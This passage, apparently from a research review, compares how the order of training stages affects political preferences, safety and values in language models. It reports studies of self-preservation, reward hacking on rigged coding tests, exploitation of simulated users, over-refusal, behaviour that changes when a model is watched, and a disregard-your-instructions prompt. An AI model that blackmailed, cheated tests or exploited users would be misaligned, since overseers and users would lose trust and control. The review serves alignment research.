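$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5,\\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5.\end{cases}$$

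For example, SFT on 60% Democratic answers gave Llama an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification score was 0.12.

The following averages cover all three models and all three pairs of groups, and use questions whose content appeared in training. Amplification is in percentage points, and the highest possible average is 25.

| Path | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 |
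| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

On questions that were not in the training data, the models still moved toward the favored group, but usually less than the mixture did. Amplification also mostly disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. It persisted when the researchers added five times as much general training data to the SFT stage.

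Part of the amplification comes from the scoring method, which counts only a model's most likely answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would match its data perfectly, yet its agreement score would be 1. When Liu and colleagues scored the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every path, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear overall. They caution that the ranking of the paths may depend on the scoring method.

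### Why swapping DPO and GRPO changes the result

Amplification was higher with DPO last than with GRPO last in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair. The exception was Qwen on education, where amplification was −5.7 with DPO last and 2.2 with GRPO last. For Llama on party, the agreement score reached 0.77 with 60% Democratic data when DPO came last, and 0.74 with 80% when GRPO came last.

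The likely reason is that DPO makes a model confident, and GRPO has little effect on a confident model. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt, and a prompt provides no training signal if all eight choose the same option. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). With balanced data, average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT but about 0.7 after SFT and DPO.

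On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.25 means probabilities of about 79% and 21%. At the sampling temperature used for GRPO, all eight answers would then agree about 31% of the time. At a confidence of 0.7, they would agree about 88% of the time, leaving GRPO very few prompts to learn from. DPO doesn't have this problem when it is the last stage, because its training pairs always contain both answers.

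But swapping the order of the algorithms also changed which one trained on unbalanced data, because only the last stage used it. This matters because DPO amplified 7.6 points more than GRPO even in the two-stage paths. Adding a balanced DPO stage before GRPO lowered amplification from 8.9 to 4.4, and adding a balanced GRPO stage before DPO lowered it from 16.5 to 12.9.

### Removing a preference that SFT has taught

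Next, Liu and colleagues gave Llama a political preference and tried to remove it. They trained 11 SFT checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. For each path, they repeated the checkpoint's original data mixture in every stage before the last, then ran the last stage separately with each of the 11 mixtures.

A second round of SFT removed every checkpoint's preference, with all 11 reaching equal agreement when the final data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. After DPO on balanced data, however, the checkpoints stayed close to where they had started.

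The loss functions explain this difference. Consider only the two groups' answers to one question, and let $q$ be the model's probability of the first. The average SFT loss is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. With balanced data the best value is 0.5, whatever the starting point. A model that gives the Republican answer a probability of 1% has a large loss on half of the examples, so SFT pushes it strongly toward the middle.

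DPO's loss depends instead on the change from the reference model. If $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of the first answer, the lowest average loss is at

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With balanced data, the last factor is 1, so the best solution is to stay at the reference model. Half the pairs push the model in each direction, and the pushes cancel exactly at the starting point.

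When most of the preference data favors the opposing answer, training lowers the odds of the answer the reference model prefers. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so the last factor is a tenth power. If the reference model favors the Democratic answer by 99 to 1, data that is 60% Republican divides those odds by about 58, and the model would still favor the Democratic answer by 1.7 to 1. Data that is 70% Republican divides the odds by nearly 4,800 and reverses the preference.

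Real training may not reach this ideal solution, but the results were similar. After SFT on only Republican answers, Llama stayed Republican under DPO with up to 60% Democratic data, became roughly neutral at 70% and became Democratic at 80%.

GRPO failed more completely, leaving the same Republican checkpoint Republican under every mixture, even 100% Democratic. A model that almost never gives the Democratic answer almost never earns the reward for giving it. The researchers had turned off the KL penalty, so a penalty for leaving the starting checkpoint cannot be the reason. When Llama started out agreeing with Democrats 98% of the time, GRPO could make it roughly neutral but not Republican.

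Paths with both DPO and GRPO retained the most. The table shows how many of the 11 starting checkpoints never reached equal agreement under any final mixture:

| Path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

When only DPO or only GRPO followed SFT, at most two checkpoints per model failed. When DPO comes before GRPO, it makes the model more confident in its old preference, so GRPO rarely samples an opposing answer. GRPO then barely changes the model, which also explains how the path with the least amplification can retain the most of its starting preference. When GRPO comes first, it can strengthen the preference, and DPO then uses the model with the strengthened preference as its reference.

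The three-stage paths also had an extra stage of training on the original mixture, so they had more training to undo. The formulas explain why balanced SFT and balanced DPO have different targets, but SFT's learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which probably helped SFT reach its target.

When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the measured preference usually reversed too, so the models had apparently learned in part to choose high or low option numbers rather than particular opinions. The results are therefore good evidence about how the algorithms overwrite one another's effects, but weaker evidence about values in the ordinary sense.

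### The same preference with different histories

Two models can reach the same final preference in different ways. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues sorted 297 Llama checkpoints by their political preference after the first SFT stage and after the last stage. They then tried to push each model toward the other party. The flip rate is the share of answers originally matching the favored party's majority answer that switch to the opposing party's.

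In one test they halved the weight change from the last stage and left earlier changes alone. In another they fine-tuned the model on 40 examples with opposing answers. The flip rates, in percent, were:

| Preference after first and last stages | Last update halved, two stages | Last update halved, three stages | 40 examples, two stages | 40 examples, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, then Republican | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
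| Democratic, then Democratic | 1 | 6 | 26 | 28 |
| Republican, then Democratic | 59 | 57 | 37 | 83 |
| Democratic, then Republican | 48 | 21 | 35 | 62 |

In models trained in two stages, halving the last update flipped about 50–60% of the answers if that stage had reversed the preference set by the first, but 1% or less if both stages had trained the same preference. The difference is partly arithmetic. If the first stage moves a weight from 0 to 0.8 and the second moves it to −0.64, undoing half of the second change brings the weight back above zero, to 0.08. If both stages move the weight in the same direction, halving the second change leaves the first in place.

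Among two-stage models that went from Republican to Democratic, halving the update flipped 94% of answers if the last stage was DPO and 38% if it was a second round of SFT. DPO's reversals therefore seem to depend on nearly the full update, though SFT's much higher learning rate may again explain some of the difference.

The result was different when the researchers used a prompt telling models to disregard their instructions and choose the other party's answer. An ordinary test of opinions would not distinguish among the two-stage models that ended up Democratic, but this prompt flipped 39% of answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, 14% if it had made the model Democratic, and 2% if it had made the model Republican. A reversed preference can therefore be easy to undo by changing the weights and still be very hard to shift with a prompt.

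A preference can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer ordinary questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. These student models moved slightly but consistently toward their teachers' opinions, although the data contained no opinion questions. Agreement scores differed by 63 points on average between the opposing teachers, but by only 1.5 to 5.6 between their students. This matters here because many developers use an earlier model's answers as SFT data for the next one.

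### The Gemini comparison

The opinion experiments used small models and artificial data. Google DeepMind's comparison used production models and Gemini's own SFT data, and it found similar safety behavior in the SFT-only and released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

Besides testing harmful requests and over-refusal, the researchers had the model speed up an algorithm inside a sealed software environment, with a timing script it could not edit, and used a second model to judge whether it cheated. They also measured how often the model recognized that it was in a test. Finally, they ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and searched the answers and reasoning for unwanted behavior, though they warn that many of the automatic detections were probably false.

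Google DeepMind had not expected the two versions to be so similar. It limits its claim to Gemini and warns that future versions may differ. Olmo 3's safety score, by contrast, rose by 18 points during reinforcement learning.

One reader who commented on the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case the comparison would not show what such training can do in general. The same reader noted that the tests of ethical dilemmas might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changed. Both objections limit what can be concluded from the measurements, though neither contradicts them.

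Another reader asked how much of the behavior came from pretraining rather than SFT. The comparison can't separate the two, because both versions had gone through pretraining and SFT. The post's title attributes the behavior to SFT, which is a stronger claim than the text's attribution to the combination. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* provides some separate evidence for inheritance through SFT data. It describes traits, such as confusion about dates, that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack.

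Another question was what counts as SFT, and in particular whether it included training on answers from a model given special instructions. If some of the SFT answers came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, SFT could pass on the effects of that training, and the SFT-only version would not really show Gemini without reinforcement learning.

### When SFT dominates and when preference data overrides it

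The results are compatible if later stages change a value only when their data contains a strong signal about it. In most standard preference data, the two answers differ more in style than in stance, so the stances set by SFT remain. When every pair contrasts one stance with its opposite, DPO can reverse the stances SFT set. Gemini would fit this explanation if its later stages rarely rewarded one answer over another for being safer.

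In on-policy training, even a strong preference signal can't reinforce a behavior that the model never produces, which is why GRPO could not change the Republican model's values. DPO avoids this problem because its preference pairs supply the missing answers, but the earlier stage still has a lasting influence through DPO's reference model.

The value gap in Gemini's later training data has not been measured. Researchers could estimate it by rating the safety of high-reward and low-reward answers, much as Bhatia and colleagues rated stances. A small gap would explain why the later stages changed so little. If the gap were large, the better explanation might be that SFT had already taught what the later stages rewarded. Scores would look the same before and after the later stages in both cases, but in the second, those stages would be actively maintaining the behavior.

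A second experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using SFT to make Gemini noticeably less safe and then running the usual later stages. If safety returned to the released model's level, the later stages must have been pushing the model toward that level in the original training too. If safety stayed low, the result would support a much stronger claim about SFT's dominance than the current comparison can.

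## Training for safety and helpfulness in each order

When Liu and colleagues swapped DPO and GRPO, they also changed which algorithm trained on the unbalanced data. Two other studies avoid this problem by using one algorithm throughout and swapping only the order of the content. That content covers safety and either general ability or helpfulness, so neither study tests personas or principles, but safety is closer to a disposition than a survey answer is. Their results seem to conflict, since models often forgot their safety training in the first study but kept most of it in the second.

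### Safety tasks and question answering

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, used SFT to train the base version of Llama 2 7B on two tasks in a row. The capability tasks were answering grade-school science questions (ARC), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and yes-or-no common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA 2). The safety tasks were labeling statements about demographic groups as toxic or not toxic (ToxiGen), answering multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ) and replying gracefully to people who object to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues).

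Let $\theta_A$ be the model after task $A$ alone and $\theta_{AB}$ the model after $A$ and then $B$. The measure of forgetting is the accuracy on $A$ that the second stage costs:

$$\text{Forgetting}_{AB} = \text{Acc}_A(\theta_A) - \text{Acc}_A(\theta_{AB}).$$

The results, in percentage points, were:

| Safety task | Capability task | Safety accuracy lost, safety first | Capability accuracy lost, capability first |
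|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | ARC | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| ToxiGen | CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| ToxiGen | CommonsenseQA 2 | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| BBQ | ARC | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.9 | 16.9 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2 | 4.4 | −1.0 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, with an average loss of 17.9 points against 3.8 for the capability tasks.

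Part of this gap arises because the measure ignores how far each task's score was above chance before the second stage. Guessing on CommonsenseQA 2 scores about 50%, and the model trained on it reached only 61%. ToxiGen training then erased 9 of those 11 points, or 84%. In the opposite order, CommonsenseQA 2 training erased 38 of ToxiGen's 41 points above chance, or 92%, so the two tasks were about equally fragile. When CommonsenseQA 2 was paired with BBQ, it lost the larger share (67% against 21%). The asymmetry remains in the pairs with ARC and CommonsenseQA.

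Ung and colleagues suggest that the model retained its performance on capability tasks because many of them share a question-and-answer format, which lets it keep one style of response. But a shared format seems to have increased the losses on safety tasks. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all require the letter of the best answer, while ToxiGen and CommonsenseQA 2 both offer two options. The safety task lost an average of 43 points in the three pairs with matching formats and 8 points in the other three pairs involving ToxiGen or BBQ. Performance on SaFeRDialogues, which requires free text, fell the least, although a separate classifier scored it and may have missed some of the decline.

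The BBQ result also bears on honesty. Half of the BBQ training questions don't give enough information to answer, and the correct response is to say so. ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer. If half of the BBQ test questions are also unanswerable, a model that gets every answerable question right but never says a question can't be answered would score about 50%. The model scored 55% on BBQ after training on ARC and 51% after training on CommonsenseQA, so it may have lost only the habit of declining to answer when it lacks enough information.

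The curvature of the loss on the earlier task may also help explain the forgetting. ToxiGen and BBQ ended in minima where the loss curved more sharply than for the other tasks, and sharpness explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting. With only six tasks, this is suggestive at best. A higher learning rate in the second stage also increased forgetting. A third stage with only 5% of the safety data, or about 110 examples for ToxiGen or BBQ, nearly restored the original accuracy.

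### Safety and helpfulness in tool use

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected to find similar forgetting in agents (models that act through software tools). The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much larger. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

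To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task, had two evaluator models score the attempts, and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety pairs, helpfulness pairs, or one set after the other. Half of the tasks were for training and half for testing, and the evaluator that scored a model's training data did not score its test.

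The original models turned out to be unsafe already, despite their developers' safety training, because they usually acted at the first opportunity. Averaging the scores in the August 2026 version over the four models and both evaluators, with $\beta = 0.05$, gives:

| Further training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
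| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Write $S$ for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training and $S,H$ for safety followed by helpfulness. Safety persistence is

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}.$$

A value of 1 means helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than one that had only helpfulness training. With the averages above, safety persistence is $(2.24 - 1.48)/(2.39 - 1.48)$, or about 0.84. Helpfulness persistence, with the roles reversed, is $(1.58 - 1.48)/(2.21 - 1.48)$, or about 0.14. Plaut instead averages the four models' separate ratios and reports 0.84 for safety and 0.11 for helpfulness. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are 0.84 and 0.04. At both settings, the confidence interval for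 helpfulness persistence includes zero.

DPO penalizes each stage for moving away from the checkpoint before it, but this does not by itself explain why safety survived, because the same penalty applied to every stage. The first safety stage raised safety by 1.04 points despite the penalty for leaving the original model, while the later helpfulness stage lowered it by only 0.15. In the reverse order, safety training lowered helpfulness by 0.63 points despite the penalty for moving away from the helpfulness-trained model. Doubling the penalty coefficient, beta, also left average safety persistence at 0.84.

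Plaut also considers the explanation that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, and is skeptical of it but hasn't ruled it out. The averages make it quite plausible. After helpfulness training alone, the average helpfulness score was 2.21, compared with 2.22 before, although the best models in the dataset scored above 2.6. Perhaps the original models had little to learn from examples of taking action. But even in the safety-trained models, helpfulness training restored only 0.14 of the 0.73 points of helpfulness they had lost. A lack of data probably wasn't the cause, since the helpfulness datasets were nearly as large as the safety datasets.

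A difference in strength between the two stages could explain the asymmetry without any special property of safety. Suppose that, in the one-weight example from earlier, safety training pulls the weight toward +1 and leaves 20% of the distance, while helpfulness training pulls it toward −1 and leaves 90%. By Plaut's formula, safety persistence is then 0.80 and helpfulness persistence is 0.02, close to the measured values. The example also correctly predicts that the order makes little difference to the final model, since the two orders ended 0.11 points apart on safety and 0.04 apart on helpfulness.

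### Why the two studies disagree

One difference is that Ung and colleagues used SFT, which in Liu and colleagues' opinion experiments erased an earlier preference that DPO left in place. But DPO overwrote helpfulness in Plaut's experiments, so using it does not guarantee that the effects of the first stage will last.

SFT on safety can also reduce capabilities. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety SFT cut Qwen3-4B's success rate on multi-turn tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. The paper that introduced the safety dataset, AgentAlign, had reported little loss, but on easier tasks. Safety training mostly preserved performance on Ung and colleagues' capability tasks, possibly because those tasks needed only a one-line answer.

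Tool use also changes what a safety score measures. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that behaved safely in text-only tests failed once they had tools. This helps explain why Plaut's original models scored so poorly after their developers' safety training. It doesn't explain which of two later stages has more effect on the final model, because both of Plaut's stages used the same tool-use tasks.

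Plaut's preferred explanation is overlap between the goals, but this looks weaker than an explanation based on the difference in strength between the stages. Checking a patient's records before changing a dose is both safe and helpful, so a safety-trained model might already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data ($R^2 = 0.01$), so the goals didn't have to conflict. But the trained models mostly learned a trade-off, in which gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$). Even training on both goals at once didn't produce strategies that satisfy both, though this may reflect a shortage of data, since few pairs suited the combined goal.

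A fair test would first adjust the stages so that each one, run alone, has an equally large effect on the score it targets, then run both orders with both algorithms on the same tasks.

### Preference training before or after task reinforcement learning

Developers must also choose whether to run reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before or after preference training. The argument for preference training first is that on-policy training reinforces what a model already does, so a model that starts out honest will mostly produce honest solutions, which the training then reinforces. If task training comes first, the model may adopt task success as its goal before it learns any values. Later preference training might then improve its answers and visible reasoning without changing that goal.

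The argument for putting preference training last is that task rewards are imperfect and sometimes reinforce cheating, which could weaken values taught earlier. A final preference stage can repair some of that damage, and it means the last updates come from data about good conduct. Qwen3 and Kimi K2, two families of open models from China, were trained on checkable tasks before general preference training.

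Nvidia has tried both orders. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters that went through preference training first, then reinforcement learning on following exact instructions, mathematics, code and software engineering. Preference training raised chat quality scores by 18 to 20 points. Although it used no coding prompts, it also raised coding scores by 9 to 11 points, apparently because the models' reasoning became less wordy and repetitive. But it lowered scores for following exact instructions by 12 to 21 points.

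For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia moved training on exact instructions to the start. That training can reduce chat quality, but a later preference stage restored it with a negligible effect on instruction following. Code and software engineering still came last. The paper concludes that no order is best for every model. However, the preference stage also changed, from about 800 steps with no KL penalty in the first model to about 30 steps with one in the second, which may be why it had so little effect on instruction following.

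Nvidia also added a stage that makes the choice of order less final. Between the task and preference stages, the model learned from its own earlier checkpoints, with a different checkpoint as the teacher for each kind of prompt. In a separate comparison, 52 steps of this distillation raised the chat score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of preference training raised it to 80.7. These scores measure chat quality, but damage to honesty might be harder to detect and repair.

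There is some direct evidence that values can survive task training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that improvements in alignment made before reinforcement learning lasted through it. Alignment also improved during reinforcement learning in the comparison run, which lacked those earlier improvements, so the rewards probably did not work against alignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a harsher experiment, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that a model could pass by cheating. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting such cheating as compatible with aligned behavior. They hoped this would stop learned cheating from spreading into broader misbehavior, but it failed. The result is only indirect evidence against teaching values first, because the documents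 taught a belief about cheating rather than a commitment to honesty.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with GRPO on simulated users, half of whom gave high ratings to answers that indulged them. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist (rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice on harmful habits (+0.81). Existing safety training filtered what GRPO could reinforce, but this protection did not always last. In the therapy setting, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted for half of the training and then became more exploitative than the smaller Qwen models.

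Eshuijs and colleagues did not test order directly, because they compared finished models without moving the safety stage. But they found that most safety benchmarks, when run before training, did not predict which models would become exploitative. A developer who teaches values first may therefore have trouble telling whether those values will survive later training.

Ordinary tests may also miss the damage afterward. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that training models to search the web left their usual refusal scores intact but made their searches much less safe under a stress test.

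These risks are a reason to do preference training both before and after task training, and to test safety in the settings where the model will work. The second preference stage has its own drawbacks, such as weaker instruction following, and no published experiment has compared all three arrangements on honesty. Developers can also train for safety during reinforcement learning. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness used chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to those chats and varied the system prompts. The tools were of no use for the requests, but these changes substantially reduced misaligned behavior when Claude was tested as an agent.

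## Teaching principles before demonstrations

Most of the stages compared so far taught a disposition through examples, given as answers to copy, pairs to rank or attempts to reward. A developer can also teach the reasons for a behavior before showing examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this order. The method starts with a model specification, a written account of how the developer wants the model to behave. A language model writes a large, varied set of documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it. The developer then midtrains the target model on these documents before training it on demonstrations, which are example conversations that follow the specification.

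According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually make the documents by splitting the specification into separate facts or values. They then generate many documents about each, varying the document type, setting and intended audience. One of the paper's own documents is a social media post in which an invented shipping auditor explains why a dispatch system must not consider anything outside its rules.

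The documents could change what the demonstrations teach because demonstrations usually have more than one explanation. Let $A$ and $B$ be two motives that might lie behind the demonstrations $D$. An ideal reasoner would update the odds between them by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both motives predict the demonstrations equally well, the middle ratio is 1, so if earlier documents raised the odds of $A$ to 9 to 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1. But a single demonstration that is ten times as likely under $B$ would cut them to 0.9 to 1. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it gives the useful prediction that early principles should matter a lot when later demonstrations are ambiguous, and much less when even a few of them favor the other motive.

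### The cheese-preference experiment

Li and colleagues first tested the ambiguous case. They wrote two specifications that justified the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One based the preferences on affordability and the other on a fondness for American culture. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

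The model trained on the affordability documents generalized to preferring cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, none of which appeared in the cheese data. The model trained on the American documents instead endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not the cheese data, showed the corresponding value less strongly.

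Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and asked whether the documents really changed what the cheese data taught. Documents praising American culture might simply make a model more pro-American, whatever training follows. To separate the two effects, they calculated an interaction for each value. If $T$ is the strength of the value, with or without the documents (doc) and the cheese data (ch), the interaction is

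$$\left[T(+\text{doc}, +\text{ch}) - T(-\text{doc}, +\text{ch})\right] - \left[T(+\text{doc}, -\text{ch}) - T(-\text{doc}, -\text{ch})\right].$$

For example, if the documents raise pro-American answers by 25 points in models with the cheese data and by 10 points in models without it, the interaction is 15 points, or 0.15. The results were:

| Model | Affordability | American values |
|---|---|---|
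| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve interactions are clearly positive, Gemma's on American values is borderline, and the other five are indistinguishable from zero. Even Llama, the model family in the original experiment, shows the effect for only one of the two values. The replication doesn't refute the original result, because it used one training run per condition and some of the original data and scoring code were not public, but it suggests that a good part of the shift comes from the documents alone.

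### Agentic misalignment in Qwen models

The more practical test concerned agentic misalignment, in which a model acting through tools does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the emails that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains why fear of termination distorts judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations without tools or emails.

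The main baseline copied the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model on answers that include reasoning about a written policy. Baines and colleagues later ran the released checkpoints through the same test. The misalignment rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Measured by | Original model | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning |
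|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Li and colleagues | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baines and colleagues | 67.4 | 47.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Li and colleagues | 54 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Baines and colleagues | 50.9 | 14.0 | 10.7 |

The fall from 54% to 7% on Qwen3 was mostly reproduced in a repeat measurement, but it is weak evidence that the documents help. Demonstrations alone accounted for 37 of the 40 points in the repeat. Qwen2.5 provides much better evidence, because demonstrations alone removed only 20 points and adding the documents removed another 45.

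More demonstrations can partly substitute for the documents. Li and colleagues held the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations left out reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they included it. But with 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. The test may have been too easy at that point to show a difference.

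The content of the specification mattered too. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases when it was trained on a specification with five rules and no explanations. Adding an explanation of the values behind each rule reduced this to 2%, while adding a similar amount of text in the form of more detailed rules reduced it only to 12%.

### When a few demonstrations contradict the principles

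Baines and colleagues tested the other half of the prediction in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing work fairly. Others described dispatchers that pick the cheapest crew. After brief instruction tuning, the models trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew always led to the same choice. In another version, 164 of the demonstrations (2%) contradicted the documents.

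In the test voyages, models had to choose between charter and price. The table shows how often, in percent, they made the choice the documents favored. The control models were trained on unrelated documents but the same demonstrations.

| Model and documents | Ambiguous demonstrations | Control | 2% contradictory demonstrations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, charter | 90 | 37 | 13 | 5 |
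| GLM-4.5-Air, price | 92 | 55 | 46 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, charter | 75 | 43 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B, price | 84 | 47 | 17 | 11 |

When the demonstrations were ambiguous, GLM trained on the charter documents scored 53 points higher than its control. With 2% contradictory data, GLM's advantage fell to 8 points and Gemma's disappeared. These models had trained on 190 million tokens of documents. Increasing that to a billion tokens for GLM raised its final charter rate only from 13% to 17%.

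GLM's price documents are an exception. The rate fell by half, but the control's rate fell by the same amount, so the documents still made a 37-point difference. Since each condition had only one training run, it's hard to know whether this reflects something about the motive or just chance.

GLM could recite and endorse the charter about equally well with and without the contradictory demonstrations, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. Reinforcement learning produced a similar gap between stated principles and behavior in a Gemma 4 model, which sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew.

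The documents protected the Qwen models somewhat better. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the Qwen2.5 demonstrations with answers that violated the specification, misalignment rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. When they replaced 20%, misalignment reached 67%, the level of the original model. Qwen3 returned to its original level only when 80% of the demonstrations violated the specification.

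It is also unclear whether the models learned from principles at all. About half of the charter documents included worked examples of the rules in action. On Gemma 3 12B, the full set raised the charter rate from 22% to 65%, while documents with only descriptions raised it to 37%. So a large part of the benefit came from demonstrations inside the documents. The models also struggled to apply rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later demonstrations. The charter documents raised GLM's use of these rules from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

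### Constitutional midtraining at 120 billion weights

Baines and colleagues cite a larger study of constitutional midtraining, which found benefits in several settings but weaker ones when models had to resist pressure or conflict. The larger study extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and generated 394 million tokens of documents about them. It midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model, Nemotron-3-Super, on an even mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining data, and a control model on the ordinary data alone.

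This study varied the order of the principles themselves. The researchers measured how similar each value's text was to that of all the others, and sorted the values into four groups from most to least central. Core ethical values scored 0.632, identity and well-being 0.598, operational safety 0.588 and honesty 0.578. Some models trained on the groups in that order and others on a uniform mix. The order had either no effect or one that soon disappeared. The scores were so close that there was little reason to expect a lasting effect. No model trained on honesty first.

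Including the documents mattered much more. The researchers tested each model after midtraining, after SFT, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics unrelated to the constitution. In these three tests, the midtrained models blackmailed 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points less often than the control, so about 95% of the initial advantage remained after the two later stages. SFT made every model blackmail more, including the control, but it barely changed the gap.

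Right after midtraining, the models also did better at resisting pressure over two turns, resolving conflicts between values, and behaving the same whether or not they were told in the prompt that someone was watching. All three advantages were gone after SFT. The study included neither DPO nor reinforcement learning, and no model received the same constitutional content during SFT, so it can't show that midtraining was the best stage for teaching that content.

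### Alignment pretraining

Principles can be taught even earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, plus 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. These documents mostly teach what to expect of an AI rather than a set of principles, so they fall somewhere between persona and principle training.

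The tests were 4,174 questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. One asks a model designing its successor whether to give it the developers' goals or its own. The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates, in percent:

| Pretraining data | Questions used to generate the documents | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
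| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

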